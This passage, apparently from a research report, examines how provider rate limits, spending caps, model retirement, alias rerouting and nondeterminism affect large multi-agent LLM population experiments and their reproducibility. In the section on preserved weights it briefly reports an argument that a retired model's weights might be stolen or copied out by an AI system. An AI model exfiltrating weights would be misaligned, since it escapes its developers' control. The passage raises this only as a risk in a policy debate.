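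Extra API keys don't help when the rate limit applies to the whole account. *User Behavior Simulation* found that adding keys made rounds faster, but under Anthropic's rules the keys would have to come from different organizations to have that effect.

### OpenAI and Google

As of 24 November 2026, OpenAI's limits are easier for a new lab to raise. Accounts move up automatically once their total credit purchases reach $5 for the Build tier, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. The table compares minimum times for the 1,000-agent example without caching.

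| Provider and tier | Monthly cap | 100 rounds on a model with tighter limits | 100 rounds on a model with looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | $500 | Fable 5.2: 33 hours | Opus 5.5: 8 hours |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | Fable 5.2: 11 hours | Opus 5.5: 3.3 hours |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | Fable 5.2: 4.2 hours | Opus 5.5: 1.7 hours |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | Sol: 17 hours | Luna: 8 hours |
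| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | Sol: 4.2 hours | Luna: 1.7 hours |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | Sol: 25 minutes | Luna: 6 minutes |

Few accounts could reach the times in the last row. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an account already using a million input tokens per minute should increase its use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An account that starts at that level and follows the rule needs about 2 hours and 10 minutes to send the run's billion input tokens, on either model.

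For each call, OpenAI counts either the estimated length of the prompt or the maximum output the researcher has set, whichever is larger. If 1,000 agents send Qian's short prompts to Sol on the Build tier, and the researcher allows up to 8,192 output tokens to leave room for reasoning, a round takes at least 8 minutes. It would take 23 seconds if prompt length determined the count. Researchers can avoid much of this delay by setting a lower maximum, as long as it doesn't cut off answers. At Anthropic, only the tokens a model actually writes count as output.

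Google's *Rate limits*, as of 26 September 2026, lists monthly spending caps of $250 on Tier 1, $2,000 on Tier 2 and at least $20,000 on Tier 3. Google may also limit spending in any ten minutes to $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier. Only Tier 3's monthly cap could cover a $5,000 run, and the $200 limit, if applied, would make that run last about 4 hours. Researchers have to log in to see each model's request and token limits.

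To reach Google's Tier 3, an account must have paid $1,000, and 30 days must have passed since its first payment. A lab that makes its first payment a week before a deadline therefore can't qualify in time. But Google counts all of the linked billing account's spending on its cloud services, so a lab that can use its university's existing account may already qualify.

Researchers can set their own spending caps. Google's caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the user has to pay for anything spent in the meantime. A spending check inside the harness, like the one Qian used, can react sooner.

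### How much limits have risen since 2025

In October 2025, the lowest tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allowed 50 requests, 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per minute on Opus 4 models. At those limits, the 1,000-agent run would have taken at least 23 days. The lowest standard tier now has the same limits for Opus 5.5 as the highest had for Opus 4 then, so the run would take 8 hours.

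Spending caps have risen too. In 2025, the standard tiers had monthly caps of between $100 and $5,000. The example run would have cost $18,750 at Opus 4's prices, so the highest of these caps would have covered about a quarter of a run per month.

Much of the rise came on 6 May 2026. *Anthropic Taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 to Double Claude Limits* (Hawley, 2026) reports that the lowest tier's input limit for Opus went from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute, and the highest tier's from 2 million to 10 million. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increases to new computing capacity, including a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs. This suggests that the earlier limits reflected a hardware shortage as well as concern about abuse, and that future limits will depend partly on how much capacity other customers use.

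OpenAI raised rate limits mainly for smaller customers. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that the GPT-5 limit on the lowest paid tier rose from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute, while the highest tier stayed at 40 million. By November 2026, the lowest paid tier had 1 million for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models, and the highest still had 40 million. The highest tier had also become easier to reach. It required $500 in payments, down from $1,000 in September 2026.

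Limits can also fall. In July 2026, Google allowed Tier 2 accounts to spend $200 in ten minutes, but by late September it allowed only $50. A researcher who plans a study around current limits may find they have changed by the time it starts.

### Batch processing

Batches of calls submitted for later processing have their own limits. Anthropic allows up to 100,000 calls in a batch and doesn't apply ramp limits to batches. On the Start tier, an account can have up to 200,000 calls waiting at a time.

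Batches work best for calls that don't depend on one another. The 10,000 choices that Ashery and colleagues collected from agents with no history would fit in one batch. But a population run needs a batch for every round, and each batch must finish before the next starts. If a batch takes an hour, 100 rounds take about four days. They take 25 days at six hours per batch, and more than three months at a full day per batch.

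Researchers can run all the repetitions during the same wait. Together, forty runs of 1,000 agents need 40,000 calls per round, which fit in one Anthropic batch, so all forty can finish in the 100 batches that one run would need. If the 50% batch discount still applies, the forty runs on Opus 5.5 would cost $100,000 instead of $200,000, well within the Scale tier's cap. A large batch might take longer than a small one, and a harness error would affect every run, so it makes sense to finish a single short run first.

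Google limits the number of tokens an account can have waiting in batch jobs. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Tier 1 limit is 3 million tokens, while one round of a single run in the example uses 10 million. Tier 2 allows 400 million, exactly enough for one round of all forty runs.

### How delays change results

If the harness carries out each action as soon as the reply arrives, the provider's speed can affect which agents succeed. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents choose each round between using one of two simulated servers and waiting. Each server could process only a few jobs per round. If jobs had been processed in order of arrival, the places would have gone to the agents whose API calls returned first, perhaps because their prompts were shorter or the model reasoned less. Ezaki and colleagues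 avoided this by collecting every agent's choice before the servers processed any jobs, then holding a lottery if too many agents had chosen the same server.

Many experiments can use the same approach. If agents must act one after another, the researcher can draw the order at random before the round and make the harness follow it, even when replies arrive late. Waiting for every reply lengthens the run because the slowest call delays the rest.

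*AI Metropolis* (2024) reduces this waiting by letting agents move ahead when no other agent's actions can affect them. With 500 agents, its simulation ran 4.15 times as fast as one in which all agents advanced together. The gain depends on agents being spread out, and is likely to be smaller in a public forum where everyone reads everything. The method also wouldn't help much when a token limit is the bottleneck, because the agents still send the same amount of text.

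When a population mixes developers' models and the harness waits for every agent to finish a round, the slowest provider sets the pace. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents use Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Start tier and 500 use Sol on OpenAI's Build tier. The Opus agents need at least 2.5 minutes per round and the Sol agents need at least 5, so each round takes at least 5 minutes. That is as fast as running all 1,000 agents on Opus 5.5 and twice as fast as running them all on Sol, because each provider handles only half the calls. If the harness doesn't wait, the Opus agents will act more often, and apparent differences between the companies' models may be caused by their rate limits.

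Long delays caused by spending caps can also distort results. If a researcher has to run one condition in October and another in November, a change in the model's behaviour between the two months could look like an effect of the experiment. Ezaki and colleagues collected replies on four days in October 2026 and found that identical prompts got different rates of response on different days. They didn't use replies from earlier sessions as controls for later ones. A researcher with a small monthly budget can follow the same principle by running a few repetitions of every condition each month.

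### What happens to failed calls

Large runs need a rule for handling calls that keep failing. Even if only one call in 10,000 failed permanently, a run of 100,000 calls would have about ten such failures.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, report how rate limits affected their data. In their game, two agents negotiated over a shared pool of resources and then bought what they wanted. If their combined purchases exceeded the pool, both got nothing that round. The harness waited a second between calls and retried up to ten times after a rate-limit error. Across 950 games, 20 decisions still failed, and the harness recorded each as a purchase of zero.

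All 20 failures involved one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Yao and colleagues had tested outside their main comparison. They left the affected rounds out of every analysis. If they had kept them, the rate limit would have made Qwen look generous, since an agent that buys nothing leaves everything to its partner. Excluding only those rounds may not remove the whole effect, however, because each game lasted four rounds and agents saw what their partners had bought. A false purchase of zero could influence the partner's later behaviour, so it would be safer to exclude the rest of that game too.

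A default of "do nothing" can also distort a population. Ezaki and colleagues treated refused or invalid answers as a decision to wait, which left more room on the servers for the other agents. In one condition, up to 6.6% of the answers from OpenAI's Luna were invalid. When they repeated part of this condition with a higher output limit, both the invalid answers and the missed deadlines fell slightly. The cause was a limit on the length of each answer, but a call that fails because of a rate limit could have the same effect if the harness also treats it as a decision to wait.

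Repeating an agent's last action when a call fails can also bias the results. In the naming game, an agent whose calls repeatedly failed would keep playing the same letter whatever its partners did, like the planted agents that overturned conventions in Ashery and colleagues' experiments.

Removing an agent whose request fails is risky because failures may not be random. When an account has little of its token allowance left, a short prompt may succeed while a long one fails. The agents with long prompts may be the ones with the most contacts or the longest memories, so a study of influence could lose its most influential agents.

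Pausing the whole round until every call succeeds is usually safest. This requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of every agent's state from which the run can continue after an interruption. *APS* (2026) used checkpoints and automatic slowing in two simulations. The one with 1 million agents took 19.55 hours with 30 API keys, and the one with 10 million took 9.56 days with 50. Checkpoints also let a run continue after a spending cap resets, if the model is still available and hasn't changed.

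The harness has to distinguish a spending cap from a rate limit. Anthropic's API returns the general error code 429 for both, with a more specific code in the error details. A harness that checks only the general code might keep retrying until the next month or, worse, enter a default action for every agent and continue the run.

Ezaki and colleagues also show how to report failures. They accepted 64,302 decisions from 66,460 requests, stored the excluded attempts separately, and used rules that ignored the content of the reply to decide whether to repeat a failed request. Without such rules, a researcher might retry the answers that look wrong and keep the ones that fit the theory. Reporting failures separately for each model and condition would show whether they were concentrated in one of them, as they were in Yao and colleagues' games.

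A researcher can also measure the effect of failed calls by causing some deliberately. In a few cheap runs, the harness could discard 1%, 3% and 10% of replies at random and apply the planned default action instead. If the group's behaviour changes at 3%, then losing 3% of calls would distort a study's results even if the losses were random.

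## How long a model stays available, and access after retirement

Researchers who can afford the API calls and work within the rate limits still have to finish their study before the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic withdrew the Claude snapshot that Ashery and colleagues used, dated 20 June 2024, from its standard service on 28 October 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat the Claude part of the naming game through that service.

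### Retired models and moving aliases

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as it stood on 3 December 2026, describes two stages before deprecation and retirement. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. OpenAI uses three stages and calls the last one "shutdown".

AWS and Anthropic use the word "legacy" differently. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon resells other companies' models, a legacy model already has a removal date, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. A researcher who reads "legacy" in Anthropic's sense could miss the date when access ends.

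Retirement is easy to notice because the API returns an error, but there is no error when a provider points an alias to a different model. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May.

Google has redirected requests for some model names that look fixed to other models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, announcing the deprecation and the switch in the same release-notes entry. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that reprints software companies' announcements. A version number therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed model, and the harness should record which model answered each call wherever the provider reports it.

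### How long models have lasted

The table shows the time from the date in a model's name, or from Google's release date, to the end of ordinary access. The dates come from the providers' own lists, including OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and from Releasebot's copy of Google's latest notes. Dates after 3 December 2026 are scheduled.

| Model | Start | End of ordinary access | Months | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
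| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 16 | 76 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 15 | 60 days |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 | 184 days |
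| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 | 92 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 (rerouted) | 17 | 29 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 4 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (rerouted) | 2 | Same day |
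| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (rerouted) | 2 | 14 days |

Recent models seem to stay available for less time, but a list of retirements exaggerates the trend because it omits models that are still running. A model from 2025 can appear on the list only if its provider withdrew it within two years. The trend still looks real at Anthropic, which had retired five of its seven models dated 2025 by 3 December 2026 and set a retirement date for a sixth.

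Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model. For Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September 2026, that date is 22 September 2027. For Opus 4.8, it is 28 May 2027, so other researchers should have at least ten months after Qian's July 2026 report to repeat its experiments. Some models stay available longer. Haiku 4.5's earliest retirement date passed in October 2026, and the model was still active in December.

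A model with no announced shutdown date can still become unavailable within months. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed no shutdown date for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but four months later Google was redirecting requests for that model to another one.

A population that mixes models can run only while all of them are available. One that combined Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could run for about 13 months, from November 2025 to the end of November 2026. If one of the models were Gemini 4 Argon, the population could run for nine weeks.

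### Notice periods and early closing

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its recent retirements have come close to that minimum. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for a preview. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots that it will shut down on 14 January 2027. This three-month notice appears to fall short of its six-month rule.

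Google promises advance notice but states no minimum notice period on its deprecation page. On 18 September 2026, it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it had not deprecated them and would serve them until further notice. On 2 November, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash with four weeks' notice before shutdown.

Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are actively using a model before they retire it, but the researchers who most need this warning may not get it. A team that finished its runs in spring and is waiting for reviewers' comments in autumn may no longer count as active, and a group hoping to replicate the study may never have used the model. Both have to check the providers' lists of model retirements themselves.

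New users can also be shut out before the retirement date. Google's September restriction had this effect, and Google Cloud, the company's service for business customers, stated in May 2026 that it blocks new access one month before a model retires. Bedrock has stricter rules for models launched since 7 September 2026. The legacy period lasts six months for most of these models and 45 days for others, and once it begins, new customers can't start using the model, including outside research groups that have never used it. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity, so a team waiting for reviews might want to send the model a cheap call every week.

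Resellers set their own retirement dates, which sometimes gives researchers more time with a model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own API on 19 February 2026, but AWS told customers in its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* to move by 28 April, nearly ten weeks later. For models launched before September 2026, AWS promises at least 12 months on Bedrock in its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

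Some older models then go into paid extended access, at a price their developer sets. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post on AWS's rules, lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens from 1 December 2025. Anthropic had retired the model on its own API a month earlier. At the extended-access price, the run of 1,000 agents and 100 rounds from the earlier examples would cost $7,500.

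### Where retirement falls in an academic project

Suppose a team starts a project on the day a model comes out. It spends two months on a pilot, six on getting funding, three on the main runs, three on analysis and writing, and six on peer review and revision. Another group then takes six months to replicate the result. These lengths are assumptions, and projects vary a great deal. The table shows when in this timeline the 14 models listed above would have become unavailable.

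| Stage | Ends in month | Models withdrawn during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Funding | 8 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Main runs | 11 | None |
| Analysis and writing | 14 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Review and revision | 20 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Replication | 26 | Claude Opus 3 |

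Only the GPT-4 and GPT-4o snapshots would have stayed available until publication. Most of the others would have lasted through the team's main runs but been retired before publication. If a reviewer had then asked for another control condition, or the team had found an error in its harness, the team could not have rerun the experiment on the same model.

This timetable is optimistic, because few projects start on the day a model is released. A team that began work with Opus 4.1 three months after its release would have lost access to the model one month into the main runs. The team would have received the 60 days' notice while it was still waiting for funding.

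Spending caps make the problem worse. An account on Anthropic's Start tier, capped at $500 a month, can spend about $6,000 over the one-year minimum life that Anthropic sets for Opus 5.5, enough for 1.2 runs of 1,000 agents. A Build account, capped at $1,000 a month, could pay for 2.4 runs. Even if the model lasted 40 months, as GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot did, the Build account could pay for only eight. Anthropic will probably retire the model before a lab on either tier can pay for forty runs.

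Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a recently released model after the pilot, running the controls that reviewers are likely to request along with the main experiment, and publishing a preprint while others can still use the same snapshot. These steps are easier for a study that costs $139 than for one that must wait for a grant.

### A study that lost two models

In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested a team of five agents that operates Android phones. They used AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps, and reran every configuration in November 2026. By then, two of the models in the original design were no longer available in a usable form.

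Favreau and colleagues replaced two models. Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The other model, Llama 3.1 70B, is open-weight, and they called it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Only one host still offered it, and that host didn't support tool calling, the feature through which a model requests an action such as tapping the screen, so they used Llama 3.3 70B instead.

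The Gemini model that Google shut down had decided what the team would do next, and the system's performance depended most on that role. When Favreau and colleagues gave the role to a much smaller model, success on a subset of 90 tasks fell from 79% to 10%. Giving the small model every other role made no significant difference.

The substitution doesn't undermine comparisons within the new study, since all the results come from fresh runs. But if the new results differ from earlier ones, the change of model is one possible reason, and nobody can test that by rerunning the old model. A lab with suitable hardware could have run its own copy of the Llama model.

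Substituting another model is riskier in a population study, where researchers often want to measure the model's own tendencies. In the naming game, the number of planted agents needed to overturn a convention differed widely between Llama 2 and Llama 3 groups, so researchers can't assume that a newer model from the same family will behave like the old one.

Favreau and colleagues also took precautions that would suit a population study. They fixed the host and numerical precision for each open-weight model except one, which had two approved hosts. They turned off automatic switching to other hosts and logged which model and host answered each call. Such a log lets a researcher find when a provider started rerouting requests, if the provider reports the change.

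### Codex in 2023

Researchers had much less warning before OpenAI shut down Codex, its family of code-writing models. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 20 March 2023 and gives its date as 23 March. Three days was too short to finish most experiments, let alone repeat them.

OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. Its list of deprecations includes one of the Codex models, code-davinci-002, a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so the extended access seems to have lasted about nine months. The replacement OpenAI recommended in that second listing, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, was due to shut down on 28 September 2026.

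OpenAI's present policy would give a generally available model at least six months, unless safety or compliance required less. But the Codex exception shows the weakness of access that depends on a company's goodwill, because it helped researchers who needed a few more months but not anyone who wanted to check those researchers' work in 2025.

### Preserved weights

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic listed the loss of research on past models, especially comparisons with newer ones, as one of the downsides of retiring models.

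Anthropic could bring back a retired model if it keeps the weights, but a commitment to store them doesn't include the work needed to let anyone outside the company use the model. Someone has to load the weights onto suitable hardware, with software that runs that particular design and splits text into tokens in the original way. The model also needs an API that accepts the old requests, and APIs change. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the temperature setting.

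The commitment also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. As written, it would not bind a new holder of the weights if the company closed or sold its assets.

### Claude Opus 3 and access by request

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process under its deprecation commitments. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and on the API by request. Anthropic said it intended to grant requests liberally.

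The API access might help with a population study, but the claude.ai subscription wouldn't, because a chat website can't replace 100,000 API calls. If Opus 3 costs as much as Opus 4 did in 2025, a 1,000-agent run would cost $18,750. The announcement doesn't specify rate limits, so a researcher would have to ask how long the run might take.

Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retirement because of its character and its popularity with users and researchers, but did not commit to doing the same for other models. Demand from researchers evidently influenced the decision, but a model could be used in dozens of published experiments without being as popular as Opus 3.

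Anthropic also supports API access to "certain retired models" in special cases, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Researchers request access through a form separate from the programme that gives them free credits, and standard prices apply.

This arrangement is the most useful for repeating an old study, because it offers the original model through an API at no more than standard prices. However, Anthropic doesn't say on the help page which models qualify or how it decides, so researchers can't promise funders that a model will be available, and journals can't assume that readers will be able to check a result. Even a short published list of models and conditions would remove much of that uncertainty.

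### Why companies retire models

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. This is plausible because each model needs hardware ready to answer requests, and an old model's hardware may sit idle for much of the day when few customers use it.

But the argument is about serving every model to everyone all the time, and researchers could manage with much less. Suppose a developer opened each retired model for one week every three months. Thirteen models of similar size could then share the hardware needed to serve one continuously. The developer would still have to maintain old software and load each model each time, so the saving would be less than thirteenfold.

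Another answer is to charge users for the extra cost. Bedrock's extended access works this way, and OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity (hardware reserved for one customer) after a model's shutdown date. But higher prices may not be enough during a hardware shortage, because a company that can sell all its computing power has little reason to reserve some for a model with a few dozen academic users. Anthropic retires models partly to make room for new ones, and Google cited capacity when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users.

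Companies sometimes reverse retirements when enough customers object. Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly restored the older model after a public outcry. Academic users are unlikely to produce that kind of pressure.

Haggstrom himself objects to keeping the weights at all. He accepts that researchers need old models for comparisons, but argues that a developer may discover an extremely dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, only after release. Tests before release can miss such abilities, and users of earlier models kept finding new capabilities for months. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, the developer should delete the weights, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Deleting them would break a promise to preserve every model.

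This is a good argument for an exception to Anthropic's promise, but a weaker one against preserving models in general, since a model in public use for two years without such a discovery is less likely to need deletion. The risk of theft does matter for proposals to store the weights in more places.

### Could a stranger repeat the run?

A useful test of any remedy is whether a researcher with no connection to the original team or the developer could use it to repeat a 1,000-agent run after the model is retired. The table shows whether current offerings from developers and resellers pass this test.

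| Arrangement | Could a stranger repeat the run? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's stored weights | No, unless Anthropic also serves the model |
| Opus 3 on the API by request | Probably, with enough money and a high enough rate limit |
| Anthropic's form for other retired models | Only if the model qualifies and Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's dedicated capacity | Only if OpenAI agrees to sell it and the lab can afford it |
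| Bedrock's extended access | Perhaps, for some models, if AWS accepts new users |
| Private arrangement with a developer for continued use on Bedrock | Only if the developer agrees |
| A retired model on Google Cloud | No, according to its May 2026 page |

Most of these options depend on a company's decision about one customer or one model. Reopening retired models on a schedule would give everyone the same opportunity to use them. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it has set no date.

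The rate limits and spending caps during the opening would matter more than its length. At Anthropic's current Scale tier rate limits for Opus 5.5, forty runs would take about 67 hours, so a week would be enough. But the lower tiers' spending caps would stop even a single run partway through. The developer would have to raise those caps for the week, or the opening would mainly help labs that already had large accounts. Researchers would also need to know the date well in advance, because many would be testing and repairing old code at the same time.

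Developers could instead deposit old weights with a trusted institution, such as a national computing centre, which could keep serving a model after its developer lost interest or went out of business. The institution would need less capacity than a commercial provider. Finishing one 1,000-agent run in a week would require processing about 100,000 input tokens per minute, a twentieth of what Anthropic allows a single Start account on Opus 5.5. Forty runs in the same week would require about 4 million per minute.

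Security would be harder, because the developer would have to trust the institution with a valuable trade secret, and the institution would have to protect it from thieves. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping dangerous models in an offline, high-security facility, where safety researchers could study them for a limited period before their deletion. A population study could run inside such a facility, since simulated agents don't need the internet. But an outside researcher would need permission to use it, and couldn't repeat the study after the models were deleted.

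Releasing an old model's weights would remove the need for permission. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the model for as long as copies existed. The developer couldn't withdraw the weights if someone later discovered a dangerous ability, and competitors could study how the developer had built the model. Those drawbacks should be smallest for models that newer open-weight systems have already overtaken. Release would also shift the cost of running the model to the researcher, who would have to find hardware to process a billion tokens of input or persuade a hosting company to offer an old model that few customers want.

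## What it means to reproduce a population result

Researchers need the original model for only some ways of checking a published result.

| Check | What it requires | What it can show | What is most likely to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis: recompute the results from saved outputs | Complete records and the analysis code | Whether the reported numbers follow from the data | Missing records |
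| Re-run: repeat the experiment on the same model | The harness, the original model and money for new calls | Whether the original runs were a fluke | Retirement, then price |
| Replication: repeat it on another model or with a new implementation | A description detailed enough to rebuild the experiment | Whether the result holds beyond one model or one piece of code | Price, and settings that newer models don't accept |

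Rate limits and spending caps matter less, unless retirement leaves a lab too little time to finish its runs.

### When the transcripts are public but the model is gone

If a team publishes every prompt and reply from its experiment, anyone can still fully re-analyze the data after the provider retires the model. They can recompute the statistics, look for misread answers, try another measure of agreement, or rerun the harness on the saved replies to check that it scored them correctly.

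Running the code on Qian's saved replies is a re-analysis, because it returns the same runs every time. Qian describes the experiment as "re-runnable at zero cost from the cache", but the cache looks up each reply by the full request, so it has nothing to return if a researcher changes a word in a prompt or asks for a ninth run. It can't show whether another eight runs would have ended the same way.

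Researchers can also do a limited replication by sending each saved prompt to a newer model and counting how often it makes the same choice. This compares how the two models respond to the same situations, but it doesn't show what a population of agents built on the newer model would do. The histories in the prompts came from the old model's choices, and agents built on the new one would soon reach situations that aren't in the record.

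Continuing someone else's run from its last saved round can fail even while the model is still available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If another account sends that reasoning back as part of an agent's history, the API drops it and answers anyway. The agents would resume without part of their memory, and the harness would receive no error.

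### Why identical prompts get different replies

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is proportional to p^(1/τ). An agent that picks M over Q 60% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it 69% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

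A model set to temperature 0 should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but it often doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the problem mainly to changes in how many requests a server is handling at once. A common earlier explanation was that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is with other customers' requests, which the researcher can't control. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the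 rounding can determine which one gets the higher probability, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token chosen.

*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. With software whose sums don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same, according to a forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to get the same effect in SGLang, a program for running open-weight models.

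A lab with its own hardware can use this software to repeat a run exactly, although a different GPU or software version may change the output. Exact repetition helps find bugs but adds no evidence about the population, since a hundred identical runs count as one observation.

Repeated prompts produce more varied replies in some models than in others. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and got distinct replies in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every reply was distinct.

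A differently worded reply may contain the same decision. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote software tests for 43 requirements three times. About 96% of its tests were valid each time, though the number of valid tests varied for ten of the requirements. The overall rate was steady because the tasks were separate and differences between runs averaged out. In a population, agents respond to each other's output, so these differences can build up.

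### How one changed reply spreads

Suppose the harness uses the same pairings in two runs of a 24-agent naming game, but in the first round one agent picks Q in one run and M in the other. That agent and its partner then have different memories in the two runs. The difference can spread to four agents by the end of the second round, eight by the end of the third, 16 by the end of the fourth, and all 24 by the end of the fifth. In a public forum, it can reach every agent at once.

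If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a different action, a run of 360 calls has a 30% chance of at least one difference. In a run of 100,000 calls, at least one difference is almost certain even if the chance per call is only 1 in 10,000.

One different action doesn't always change the result. Some of Qian's incentive combinations ended the same way in all eight runs, but others didn't. Researchers re-running a study should therefore try to reproduce how often each outcome occurs instead of the original transcript.

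Researchers can also measure how much of the variation comes from the model by fixing several sets of pairings and running each set more than once. If results differ as much between runs with the same pairings as between runs with different pairings, most of the variation comes from the model's replies.

### The loss of temperature settings

Since 21 October 2026, the latest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets temperature, top_k or top_p, according to Anthropic's *API versions*. (Top_k limits sampling to the k most likely tokens, and top_p to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.) Claude models from version 4.7 onwards already rejected non-default values, according to Anthropic's list of deprecations. Researchers can still vary these settings on older Claude models by requesting the earlier API version, but only until Anthropic retires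 those models.

Anthropic's newest client libraries, the code packages that many harnesses use to send requests, request the October version by default. A script that sets the temperature may therefore stop working after a routine update. The failure is easy to notice, but a researcher who fixes it by deleting the temperature line will then run the agents at the default temperature, which may not match the earlier runs.

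The change prevents anyone from repeating a temperature-0 study at the same setting on a recent Claude model. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature either.

Researchers also lose a way to vary randomness deliberately. A little randomness might help a group escape a bad convention, but too much might stop it from agreeing at all. Raising the temperature would have been an obvious next test after Qian's agents failed to stay spread out, but Opus 4.8 doesn't accept a temperature setting.

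Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts instead. Telling agents to be unpredictable is a poor substitute for a higher temperature, because it also changes the instructions under study. When agents choose from a short list of actions, the harness can replace, say, 5% of their choices with random ones. This lets the researcher control precisely how much randomness to add, but unlike a higher temperature, it doesn't make agents more likely to act on choices they were already unsure about. Random replacement is also hard to apply to conversation.

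### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that ChatGPT's models performed very differently on some tasks in June 2023 than they had in March. Dated snapshots partly prevent such changes by fixing the model's weights, but a provider can still change the software around a snapshot.

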